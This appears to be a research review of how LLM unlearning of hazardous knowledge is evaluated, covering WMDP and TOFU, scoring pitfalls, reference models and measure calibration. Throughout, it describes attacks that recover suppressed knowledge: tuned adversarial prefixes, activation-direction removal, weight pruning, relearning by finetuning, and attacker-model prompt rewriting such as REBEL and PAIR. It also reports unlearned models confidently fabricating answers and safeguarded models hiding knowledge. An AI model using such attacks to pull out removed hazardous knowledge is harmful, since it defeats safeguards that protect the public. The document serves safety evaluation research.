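Papers usually treat 25% on WMDP as the ideal result. A method that removed only hazardous knowledge should often score higher. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them don't test dangerous knowledge. Their model had scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

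(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

If it knew all 20, it would score 37%.

*SHRED* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the training text. Only 46.1% of the correct cybersecurity answers share even one long keyword with the forget set, compared with 92.9% in biology, and many of the matches are coincidences. Removing everything the forget set teaches should therefore leave much of the cybersecurity score intact. OrthoGrad lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score to 25.0%, but the resulting model also scored only 30% on the safe questions, which suggests that it lost the ability to answer and not just the hazardous knowledge.

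### Losing the wrong facts

A model can lose harmless knowledge in unlearning and still keep most of what it was meant to forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. After RMU, one of these methods, direct questions recovered only 4% of the targeted facts, but direct and indirect questions together recovered 80%. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 86% to 84%, but its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero.

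The name "Challenger" alone could disable the RMU model. When the researchers asked which letter is the first to appear twice in that word, the model just repeated the word "Answer". Thaker and colleagues had seen something similar when they inserted a forget-set term into MMLU questions. *BLUR* (2025) found other methods relatively robust to that change on other datasets, so RMU may be unusually sensitive to single words.

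Unlearning can also lower accuracy on unrelated subjects. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, unlearned 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages, one at a time, from another Llama model. With gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about the unlearned passages, 3.6 points on questions about the same subject and 2.9 points on questions about different subjects.

Better retain data helps a model stay accurate on retained questions. When Peleg and colleagues used a retain set that included close neighbours of the forgotten topic, the model scored 45.2% on those questions after unlearning with gradient difference, compared with 23.8% using an older dataset. It had scored 51.1% before unlearning.

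Repairing the damage afterwards is riskier. Ko and colleagues retrained a model that had stopped giving harmful answers after LLMU, using the safe questions it now failed. One form of retraining raised the share of harmful answers from zero to 10%, and another raised it to 90%. In the second case, at least, the damage seems to have kept the harmful answers from appearing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers an explanation: many methods disrupt internal representations that harmful and harmless abilities share, and finetuning easily restores those representations.

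### Scores near zero on written answers

On benchmarks like TOFU, evaluators compare a model's written answers with the original ones, and here too a low score can come from a broken model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn, then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. The model wrote "always" over and over and scored 0.00 on all three of the usual measures: the probability of the original answer, word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio in which lower means more forgetting.

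NPO produced the opposite problem. The original answer to another question was that the author typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." This gives the same fact, but the probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20.

Li, Wang and colleagues trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so pushing one answer down pushes others up. If the others keep their relative sizes, an answer with probability q rises to

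q × (1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old)

when the original answer falls from p_old to p_new. Suppose the original sentence has a probability of 90% and a paraphrase has 6%. Cutting the original to 1% lifts the paraphrase to 59%.

A model that knew nothing about the author would also guess English, so this one example proves little. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which a language model judged the NPO model's answers to be considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than a reference model's were. The researchers also found that, early in training, gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probabilities of the most likely alternative answers. Gradient ascent later made those probabilities collapse too, while NPO kept them high.

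Their remedy suppresses the model's own most confident answers along with the original one. On Zephyr-7B, the stronger version scored 26% on WMDP-Bio and 54% on MMLU, compared with 29% and 55% for RMU. These scores are based only on the model's choice of answer letter, so they don't show whether it can still give the hazardous facts in other words.

### Does the model admit what it no longer knows?

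A model that had lost some knowledge cleanly could say so when asked. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this after each of nine unlearning methods, mainly using Zephyr-7B. After RMU, the model refused or admitted uncertainty on 1.4% of WMDP-Bio questions, slightly less often than before unlearning. Instead, it made up answers, including a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart.

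The NPO model could hardly answer questions. It got 53 right on a test of world knowledge, down from 1,591 before unlearning, and its score for following instructions fell from 99% to zero. Its MMLU score was still 43.7%, so letter scoring did not reveal most of the decline.

Gu and colleagues then added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the WMDP questions. Models unlearned by gradient ascent and related methods chose it often, but they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. The models were avoiding the first four letters rather than reporting a lack of knowledge. When the researchers shuffled the options, so that the added one was no longer always fifth, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather remark 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

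Training can produce more refusals. Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, starts with an RMU model and trains it so that its activations on forget text move towards those associated with saying "I don't know". The model then refused 60.9% of questions, and 45.4% still counted as refusals after a follow-up asking whether it was sure it didn't know. The follow-up is a lenient check, because a plain "yes" counts as a refusal, so a model that agrees with everything would pass. In a longer test with rephrased questions, refusals fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

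As Maini and colleagues warned, a refusal doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. In the second model that Gu and colleagues tested, training on "I don't know" answers raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0%. But the model still scored 70.7% on multiple-choice questions about the material it was meant to forget, compared with 71.1% before unlearning.

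## How can a test report failure when the knowledge is gone?

A test can also report failure when the model no longer has the knowledge. To extract hidden knowledge, an evaluator first has to give the model something, such as text to train on or an automatically tuned prompt, and this may contain the answer or make it easier to guess. Feng and colleagues ran experiments on this information injection and concluded that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. Their experiments show that a test can raise a model's score without drawing on leftover knowledge, but they give weaker evidence that this explains the failures other researchers have reported.

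### Training a model that had never seen the facts

Phi-1.5, a small language model, came out before TOFU existed, so its training data can't have included TOFU's invented authors, which makes it a ready-made reference model. Feng and colleagues produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others they had held back. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly. Their chart's scale runs from 47.5% to 60%, so the gain was probably at most about 12 points.

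The training raised Phi-1.5's score on the authors even though it had no knowledge of them to recover. An evaluator who gave the same training to an unlearned model would also see its score on the forgotten authors rise, and would probably conclude that the unlearning had failed.

The questions seem easy to guess. If they have four options, like the other questions in the paper, random guessing should get 25% right, yet Phi-1.5 got about half right before any training. The right answers may tend to be longer than the wrong ones, or to suit the nationality that an author's name suggests. Training could teach a model to use such patterns, or to answer in the expected format. Feng and colleagues write that the training may have introduced knowledge about the forget set, but better guessing would give the same result.

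There may also be a more ordinary leak between the training and held-out questions. The paper treats the held-out questions as being about different people, but it doesn't describe any step that keeps an author's ten questions together. If the split were purely random, 94% of the authors would have at least one question among the 500 used for training. A training question that revealed an author's birthplace could then help with a held-out question about her native language.

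The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Deeb and Roger's control used randomly generated birth years, which have no pattern to learn, and the untaught model stayed near chance.

### Matching the format of the unlearning data

A second experiment tested how much relearning depends on the format of the retraining data. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions about WMDP-Bio material, and another unlearned with RMU on running text. They retrained each model on up to 50 retain-set samples, once in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the retraining data matched the format of the unlearning data.

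They present this as evidence of information injection, but it seems to point the other way. All the tests used multiple-choice questions, so if retraining worked by teaching the model answers or how to take tests, multiple-choice samples should have helped both models most. Instead, each model gained most from the format used in its unlearning, which is what we'd expect if retraining undoes the unlearning. The evidence is thin either way, because the two models differed in both method and format, and the experiment can't separate the effects of each.

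In practice, the risk is that an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model will choose the wrong format, see little recovery after a few samples, and pass a model that still has the knowledge.

### One prefix for every question

Prompts can inject information too. Łucki and colleagues introduced the prefix attack that Diamant and colleagues later used in WMDP++. It puts a string of about 100 tokens in front of every question. An automated search tunes the string to make the unlearned model's activations and output resemble the original's. The search uses six WMDP questions that the original model got right and the unlearned one got wrong.

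On WMDP-Bio, the prefix raised their NPO model from 29.5% to 46.0% and the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues then checked whether the RMU model could also write the answers:

| Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Bio | Choosing a letter | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| RMU with the prefix | 53.9% | 26.3% |

The prefix restored about 70% of the performance the model had lost on multiple-choice letters, but only 32% of what it had lost on written answers. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack may improve only multiple-choice performance and so overstate what the model knows.

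That reading is fair for the letter score, but it understates the written one. The 25% chance level of a four-option test doesn't apply to the written score of 26.3%, because the model has no options to choose from. The prefix more than doubled the model's success rate, adding about 200 correct answers. Some of these may still be guesses. RMU models tend to write gibberish about hazardous topics, and one that writes coherently again will get some questions right from knowledge of ordinary biology. Łucki and colleagues noticed that with the prefix, their model discussed WMDP questions fluently but was often wrong and overconfident. Without a reference model, we can't tell how many of the 200 answers came from the forgotten material.

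### Is there room for the answers in the prefix?

Feng and colleagues also argue that the prefix might contain the answers. Their argument is a count of bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. WMDP-Bio has just under 1,300 questions, the model got about 55% of them right, and its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so

bits needed ≈ 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430

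bits available ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

On these figures, the prefix is just big enough to hold every answer the model got right.

The first figure is too high because it includes all the correct answers, and the model already got 29.9% right without the prefix. Suppose the prefix supplied a share x of the answers and the model still got 29.9% of the rest right. Then x + 0.299 × (1 − x) = 0.539, so x is about 34%, which comes to roughly 870 bits for 1,273 questions.

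An efficient code would need even less, since it could tolerate scattered errors instead of spelling out a chosen set of answers perfectly. If the correct letters are random and the model knows nothing, the theoretical minimum for a score of s on n questions is

n × [2 − H(s) − (1 − s) × log₂ 3]

where H(s) = −s × log₂ s − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s). For a score of 53.9%, this is about 350 bits. The prefix therefore has about four times the room it would need, and Łucki and colleagues set 100 tokens as the minimum length, so it may have had more. The case for sufficient capacity is better than Feng and colleagues' own numbers suggest.

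### Could six questions supply hundreds of answers?

Even if the prefix has room for all the answers, it contains them only if the search put them there, and it's hard to see how the search could have done that.

The search judged each candidate prefix on six questions, whose correct answer letters contain 12 bits of information. The original model's activations contain far more, but they came from the same six questions, and a candidate gained nothing by helping with the other 1,267. Teaching the model all six answers would have raised its score by less than half a percentage point, but the score rose by 24 points, or about 306 questions.

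More likely, the prefix switches off the unlearning. Łucki and colleagues designed the attack to stop an RMU model from recognising hazardous text. One change can do this for every question, so the prefix needs to carry very little information.

Two of their other results on the same RMU model support this. Its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, when they removed certain directions from its activations, and to 54.0% when they deleted 0.9% of its weights. Neither method adds text to the prompt. The first result also shows that capacity alone is a poor guide to where the answers came from. The edit uses a separate direction for each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 numbers in all, which would look very suspicious judged by capacity. But it only takes something away from the activations, and it's the same for every question.

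Testing tuned prefixes on a model that really lacks the knowledge would help show whether the prefixes themselves supply answers. The closest case is Diamant and colleagues' Llama RMU model, whose score hardly rose under attack. If tuned prefixes routinely supplied answers, its score should have risen as the other models' scores did, but the model may have been too damaged to use an answer hidden in its prompt.

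The attack also gives inconsistent results. Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4% with it on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, whereas Łucki and colleagues had reported 53.9% for the same model.

### Copying from a model that had memorised the test

Feng and colleagues show more directly that a prefix can raise a score when there is no unlearning to undo. They trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, memorising the test questions instead of learning the subject. They then used seven WMDP-Bio questions to tune a prefix on this model. When they put the prefix in front of the questions they gave to the ordinary version, that version's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

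This is a worst case, because the model that they used for tuning contained the answers to the whole test. Still, it's less artificial than it sounds, because Łucki and colleagues also tuned their prefix using a model that contained many of the answers, Zephyr-7B before unlearning. In both cases, information could have passed from the model to the prefix, though only through six or seven questions.

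But the experiment doesn't show that the answers came that way. An overfitted model is very good at turning a four-option question into a letter, and the prefix may have transferred some of that skill. A model with one billion parameters may well contain knowledge of biology that it can't express by choosing a letter. In that case the prefix would have done what such attacks are meant to do, which is bring out knowledge that was already there.

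Researchers could test whether the prefix carries answers or a skill by overfitting the model on half of the test, then scoring the ordinary model with the prefix on both halves. A skill should improve scores on both halves, while memorised answers should help only on the half used for overfitting. Feng and colleagues report no such comparison. Their result is a good reason not to treat a higher score under a tuned prefix as proof of failed unlearning, but it doesn't show how much of the RMU model's 24-point rise was injected by the prefix.

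### Tuning a prompt for each question

The objection is far stronger when the search tunes a new prompt for every question. A prefix shared by 1,273 questions can hold about 1.2 bits per question. Five tokens tuned for a single question can hold about 75 bits, and the correct letter takes only 2. A prompt tuned for one question also doesn't have to work on questions that weren't used in the search.

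Feng and colleagues ran this kind of test on the first 100 questions of each part of WMDP. For each question, a search looked for a short string of tokens that would produce the correct answer, and the attempt counted as a success if the string was short enough. They used three rules for what counted as the model's answer. These are the biology results for Zephyr-7B:

| Model | Best of the four letters | Letter most probable of all tokens | Written answer |
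|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98% | 90% | 31% |
| RMU | 93% | 42% | 25% |
| NPO | 86% | 47% | 43% |

With the tuned strings, the original model got 98% of the letters right, though it scores about 64% on plain questions across the full test. It can't have known the answers to all the rest, so the strings must have pushed it towards many of the correct letters. The RMU model's 93% is therefore almost no evidence of what it remembers.

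The last column is even odder: with tuned strings, the NPO model wrote the right answer more often than the original model did. Some of the 12-point difference could be luck, since there were only 100 questions, but a test of leftover knowledge shouldn't give the original model the lower score, because unlearning shouldn't add knowledge of biology.

The middle column is more informative. There, the correct letter had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and RMU cut the success rate by more than half. On chemistry, which neither method had targeted, the RMU model scored 92% and the original 90%. Tuned strings were evidently less able to overcome the unlearning under this rule, though either removal or strong suppression could explain that.

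The same researchers also used a measure from earlier work on memorisation that tries to allow for what the prompt contributes. The adversarial compression ratio is

(tokens in the answer) / (tokens in the shortest prompt found that produces it)

A high ratio suggests that much of the answer came from the model. On WMDP-Bio, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO. Using the ratio is a sensible way to limit injection, but a token chosen by a search can carry more information than a token of ordinary English. Two tokens picked freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 30 bits, enough to single out one possibility in a billion. A five-token answer made of predictable words may contain less information than that, even though its ratio to those two tokens would be 2.5.

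### Attackers that know the answer

Some automated attacks use a second language model instead of strings of tokens. It rewrites the question until the target model gives the answer. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries up to 4,220 prompts per question, keeping and varying the ones that work best. The attacking model doesn't need the target's weights, but it does receive the hidden answer and an instruction not to reveal it.

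They tested the attack on 100 WMDP-Bio questions with six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Unlearning method | Plain question | Best of 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL, which trains the model to say it doesn't know | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL, which trains it to copy an edited version of its own output | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO, which trains it to prefer saying it doesn't know | 28% | 58% | 69% |
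| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| Gradient difference | 21% | 24% | 31% |

Rybak and colleagues conclude that unlearning had left the knowledge in place. But 93% is too high to be a measure of memory. In the independent researcher's tests described earlier, the same Llama model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. The 100 questions may have been easier than average, and a good prompt can also raise an ordinary model's score, but Che and colleagues' best prompt attack raised a similar model's score only from 70% to 75%.

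The way REBEL counts successes can explain the excess. It stops as soon as one prompt makes the right option the most probable, and it has thousands of attempts. As with repeated sampling, a model that makes a new guess each time the wording changes will soon pick the right letter by chance.

Some prompts also help the model more directly. On close multiple-choice questions, the attacking model is instructed to add keywords unique to the correct answer. In one published biology example, the rewritten question asks about a different effect from the original, so a model could choose the right letter for another reason. In a published run on TOFU, the hidden answer was that growing up in Karachi had influenced an invented author's writing and her understanding of geology. The unlearned model had named Karachi when asked the plain question, so it still had some of the knowledge, but the prompt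 that finally counted as a success already mentioned geology.

REBEL's low scores are also hard to interpret. The attack doesn't always force the right answer, since two of the six models stayed close to 30%. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers drew 1,000 samples. These two models may have lost the knowledge, or they may give much the same letter whatever the prompt.

Rybak and colleagues found that NPO and SimNPO had similar results on WMDP under standard measures and in a relearning test, but very different results under REBEL, with 60% for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU the order was reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. They take this to mean that resistance to prompts is separate from resistance to retraining. It could also mean that REBEL partly measures how easily rewording a prompt changes a model's answer.

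Diamant and colleagues ran into the same problem while building WMDP++, and dropped the attack PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) because of it. PAIR uses one language model to write prompts and another to judge the replies, and often succeeds in fewer than 20 attempts. In some cases, the prompt-writing model stated the right answer in its introduction to the question. The team could detect this by checking whether the reply only repeated a fact from the prompt.

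Indirect hints were harder to catch. In the example the team printed, the introduction describes the process that the question asks the model to name but never states the answer, so no check for repeated text would find the hint. The team judged that such hints made the results unreliable and left PAIR out of the benchmark. They don't report how often the hints appeared, so we can't tell how much they would have inflated the scores.

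An attacker could realistically use attacks like these to find a style of prompt that also works on other questions. But someone who wants a hazardous fact can't run a search that depends on already knowing it, so success on the question used in the search is weak evidence about what that person could get from the model.

### Testing on facts the model wasn't given

The obvious remedy is to score the model only on facts that the test didn't supply. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows how much difference this can make. On one topic with 20 questions, the unlearned model began with none right. The researchers then retrained it on some of the questions for 1,000 steps and tested it on the rest:

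| Questions used for retraining | Correct answers on the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 18 |
| 5 | 1 of 15 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 |

If the model had learned all ten training questions in the last row, it would have answered 11 of all 20 questions correctly, or 55%. An evaluator who tested it on the whole topic would have reported that more than half of the knowledge came back, even though retraining during the test had supplied ten of the eleven answers. The sample is small, so one correct answer in ten is compatible with a true rate of 40%. Retraining also had some effect on other topics. After 200 steps of retraining on two topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on three others, and after 1,000 steps it correctly answered 9 of 60.

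In the simplest form of injection, the test teaches a fact and then asks for it. Held-out questions guard against this, as in Deeb and Roger's design. The prefix attack already has much of this protection, because its search used only six of the 1,273 questions.

Holding out questions doesn't solve the whole problem. The Phi-1.5 questions were held out, and the score still rose. To measure how much of a gain comes from better guessing, the evaluator has to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger had this control only for the invented birthdays.

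The main result probably holds despite this objection. If unlearning cut a model's WMDP score from 65% to about 30%, recovering 88% of the original score would mean a rise of about 27 points. The Phi-1.5 effect was at most about 12 points, on questions that seem unusually easy to guess. Even if retraining on WMDP had taught test-taking equally well, more than half of the recovery would remain unexplained.

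Evaluators can also check for injection by giving the original model the same help. Solved examples of school and college biology questions doubled the WMDP score of Diamant and colleagues' ELM version of Zephyr-7B, but the original model's score fell from 65.9% to 63.6% when it was given the same examples. The original model had been getting about a third of the questions wrong, so it should have improved too if the examples had contained useful answers. The ELM model's gain therefore almost certainly came from knowledge it still had.

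*Do LLMs Really Forget?* warns that a model may infer answers from related facts, and neither kind of control settles how to treat those answers. Holding out a question won't show whether the model remembered the answer or inferred it.

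## How can the test itself be checked?

Feng and colleagues' Phi-1.5 experiment showed that a relearning test can raise the score of a model with nothing to recover. Calibration extends that kind of check to any test. The evaluator runs the test on some models that certainly have the knowledge and others that certainly lack it, then counts the wrong verdicts.

Let a be the share of knowledgeable models that the test passes as clean, and b the share of ignorant models that it fails. These are the test's rates of false success and false failure. A pass multiplies the odds that the knowledge is gone by

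(1 − b) / a

Suppose a test wrongly passes 3 of 30 knowledgeable models and wrongly fails 3 of 30 ignorant ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the knowledge was removed by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises a 50% probability to 90%. Even a perfect record on 30 knowledgeable models leaves some doubt, because a test that wrongly passes 9% of such models would still fail all 30 about 6% of the time.

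These rates apply to the model under test only if the calibration models resemble it. The test easily detects knowledge in a model that recites the facts on request, so an evaluator who calibrates only on such models will underestimate how often the test misses hidden knowledge.

### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, calibrated twelve measures of forgetting on TOFU. They trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, half of them with the facts about 20 of the invented authors and half without. All 60 also learned about the other 180 authors. A measure might tell the two groups apart by the style of their training text, so the researchers varied that text:

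| 30 models with the knowledge | 30 models without it |
|---|---|
| Original questions and answers about the 20 authors | No text about the 20 authors |
| The same questions with reworded answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of celebrities |

They trained each version at five learning rates and saved it at two points, which gave ten models per version.

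They call a measure faithful if it gives higher scores to models with the knowledge than to models without it. They report faithfulness as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen knowledgeable model scores above a randomly chosen ignorant one. Random scoring would get about 0.5. Thirty models in each group make 900 pairs, so a faithfulness of 0.95 means that the measure puts about 45 pairs in the wrong order.

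To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues started with about 400 models on which unlearning had been attempted, using eight methods. For each measure, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that still scored as knowledgeable on that measure. They then changed the remaining models in two ways to see whether they would still score as lacking the knowledge.

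The first change was one pass of retraining on the forget set, which they also gave to reference models:

relearning robustness = min(1, rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score)

A low value means that the unlearned model picked up the facts faster than a model meeting them for the first time, so the measure had probably missed something. The second change was quantization, which stores the weights less precisely and adds no information:

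quantization robustness = min(1, score before / score after)

(The paper's labels for "before" and "after" are swapped, but its description of the measure requires this order.) If rounding the weights makes the score jump, the knowledge was there already. Dorna and colleagues combined the results with harmonic means, which one low value pulls down sharply. These are seven of the twelve measures:

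| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap after a simple jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
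| MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the best overall, measures how much of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, one at a time. MinK++, the worst overall, is a membership-inference test, which uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data.

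The truth ratio, which Dorna and colleagues rescaled so that higher values mean more knowledge, sorted the 60 models best. The probability of a reworded answer sorted them worst, putting about 261 of the 900 pairs in the wrong order, but it had the highest relearning robustness. Stability alone is little evidence that a measure works, because a measure that gave every model the same score would be perfectly stable.

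None of the 30 knowledgeable models used to measure faithfulness had been through unlearning, so the truth ratio's score of 0.95 shows only how well it detects knowledge that has not been suppressed. The relearning column is a better guide to how well it detects suppressed knowledge, and the truth ratio does poorly there. Its faithfulness score may also be partly due to the ten ignorant models that had been trained on wrong answers. Those models should favour false answers more than a model that was never taught the subject, which makes them easier to distinguish from the knowledgeable ones.

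The twelve measures don't include the letter scoring that most WMDP results depend on, and the calibration models are all small and learned invented facts in a short finetuning run. The rankings may not carry over to other settings. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran the same kind of calibration on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall and a version of ROUGE ranked second, although ROUGE had been among the weaker measures on text alone. Fill-in-the-blank and classification tests gave stable results but separated the two groups of models poorly.

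### A ranking that the ideal model would lose

Models with a known history can also reveal a bad scoring rule. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, and their measures included a forgetting score from 0 to 1, where higher means that the model shows less trace of the facts. Gradient difference scored 0.97, while the reference model scored only 0.31, presumably because a model can predict much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact.

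If the ranking combines only forgetting and general usefulness, gradient difference comes first with 0.87. The reference model, which is what unlearning is supposed to produce, would get 0.47, the harmonic mean of 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for usefulness. The ranking would therefore place a model that overshot far above the reference model.

Dorna and colleagues' main ranking adds a third part, which measures how closely a model matches the reference model on membership-inference tests. With this part included, gradient difference drops to last place with a score of 0.009, and SimNPO leads with 0.53, close to the reference model's 0.58.

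### Models that never read the biology

A reference model for hazardous knowledge must be trained from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using 550 billion tokens for each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text about the topics of WMDP-Bio.

A language model extracted specialist terms from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Both filters treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. The strong filter deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a trained classifier to decide which suspect documents to delete, and removed only 4.96% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to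 the computation used for training.

The filtered models are only approximately ignorant. According to the longer 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance*, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, so a few will have slipped through. Between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set, were harmless, so the filtered models also missed some ordinary science.

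O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two ways. In the first, the prompt included the question and all four options. In the second, the prompt included only the question, and the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
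| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both filtered models scored about the same as blind guessing when the options were hidden, but 9 or 10 points above chance when the options were shown, which is at least six standard errors on a set of 868 questions. An evaluator who expected 25% from a model without the knowledge would have failed two models that had read almost none of the material. The extra points could come from ordinary biology that helps a model rule out options, from clues in the wording or from documents that got past the filter, and these results can't distinguish among the three.

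With the usual correction for guessing, the estimated share of answers known is 24% for the unfiltered model and 14% for the strongly filtered one. So more than half of the unfiltered model's estimated knowledge doesn't depend on the removed documents. The gap might be wider in stronger models, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped at a model size and training length that gave a score of about 50% on the full benchmark.

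O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard, which appeared as RR in Che and colleagues' tests, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. On the plain multiple-choice test, models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models, which O'Brien and colleagues count in its favour. But scoring below a model that never learned the material suggests that circuit breaking interferes with the ability to answer. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking and left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so the models with the lower scores had been hiding the knowledge, while the filtered models lacked it.

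The filtered models also show how fast a model learns the material when it starts without it, a baseline that most relearning tests lack. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the forget-set papers for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Many unlearned models recover the material within 50 steps, which is hard to explain as fresh learning given this baseline. The comparison is rough because the experiments showing such fast recovery used different models and retraining text.

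O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think a lack of good training text is more likely to be the limiting factor.

### Questions that a model can guess

WMDP-Bio has a flaw that lets many of its questions be answered correctly without any knowledge of biology. The 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* reports that choosing the longest of the four options gives the right answer 46% of the time. The best-known unlearned models score well below that, at around 30%.

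To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions. They dropped every question that all three models still answered correctly, which left 868 of the original 1,273. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20 questions (one in 64), so luck explains few of the roughly 400 removals. For the version with hidden options, they dropped questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

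The first filter probably also removed some questions that were fair tests of knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

Invented facts can be guessable too. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar gave Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors before it had seen anything about them. It got more than 63% right, while random guessing among six options would get about 17%. In the example they print, the question asks how an author uses her Chilean background, and only one of the six options fits someone from Chile. They removed the guessable questions before testing any unlearning method. Without that step, even perfect forgetting would have looked like a clear failure.

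### What should an ignorant model score?

Because some WMDP questions are harmless, Easley and Farquhar estimated that a model would still score between 30% and 37% on the cybersecurity part after ideal unlearning. The higher figure assumes that the model can answer all the harmless questions, and it may be more accurate because those questions are mostly basic.

The small sample adds more uncertainty. It had 20 harmless questions out of 128, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%. With a 10% share and 58% accuracy on the harmless questions, the target would be 28%. With a 23% share and perfect accuracy on them, it would be 42%. A target of 25% is therefore too low for this benchmark, but the evidence isn't precise enough to replace it with a single figure.

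Easley and Farquhar's own model ended at 37% accuracy, inside the range they considered ideal. This is weak evidence of precise forgetting, because they set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%. A model could reach the same total by losing the harmless facts and keeping some hazardous ones. Scoring the questions on harmless and hazardous facts separately would show whether this happened.

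### Attacking a model that has nothing to recover

Evaluators can also use O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to calibrate attacks. One attack made small changes to the models' activations, tuned on 32 questions that weren't part of the test. It was surprisingly effective on models that had barely seen the material when the answer options were shown, but it failed when they were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

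A failed experiment in the 2025 version supports the same conclusion. The researchers had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false content, hoping that training on them would make the models' ignorance more durable. Instead, the training often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers think it probably made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions, although some true statements may have survived the rewriting.

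These results support Feng and colleagues' objection better than the Phi-1.5 experiment does, because they involve WMDP itself. They also suggest a partial remedy, since the activation attack worked only when the model could compare the options.

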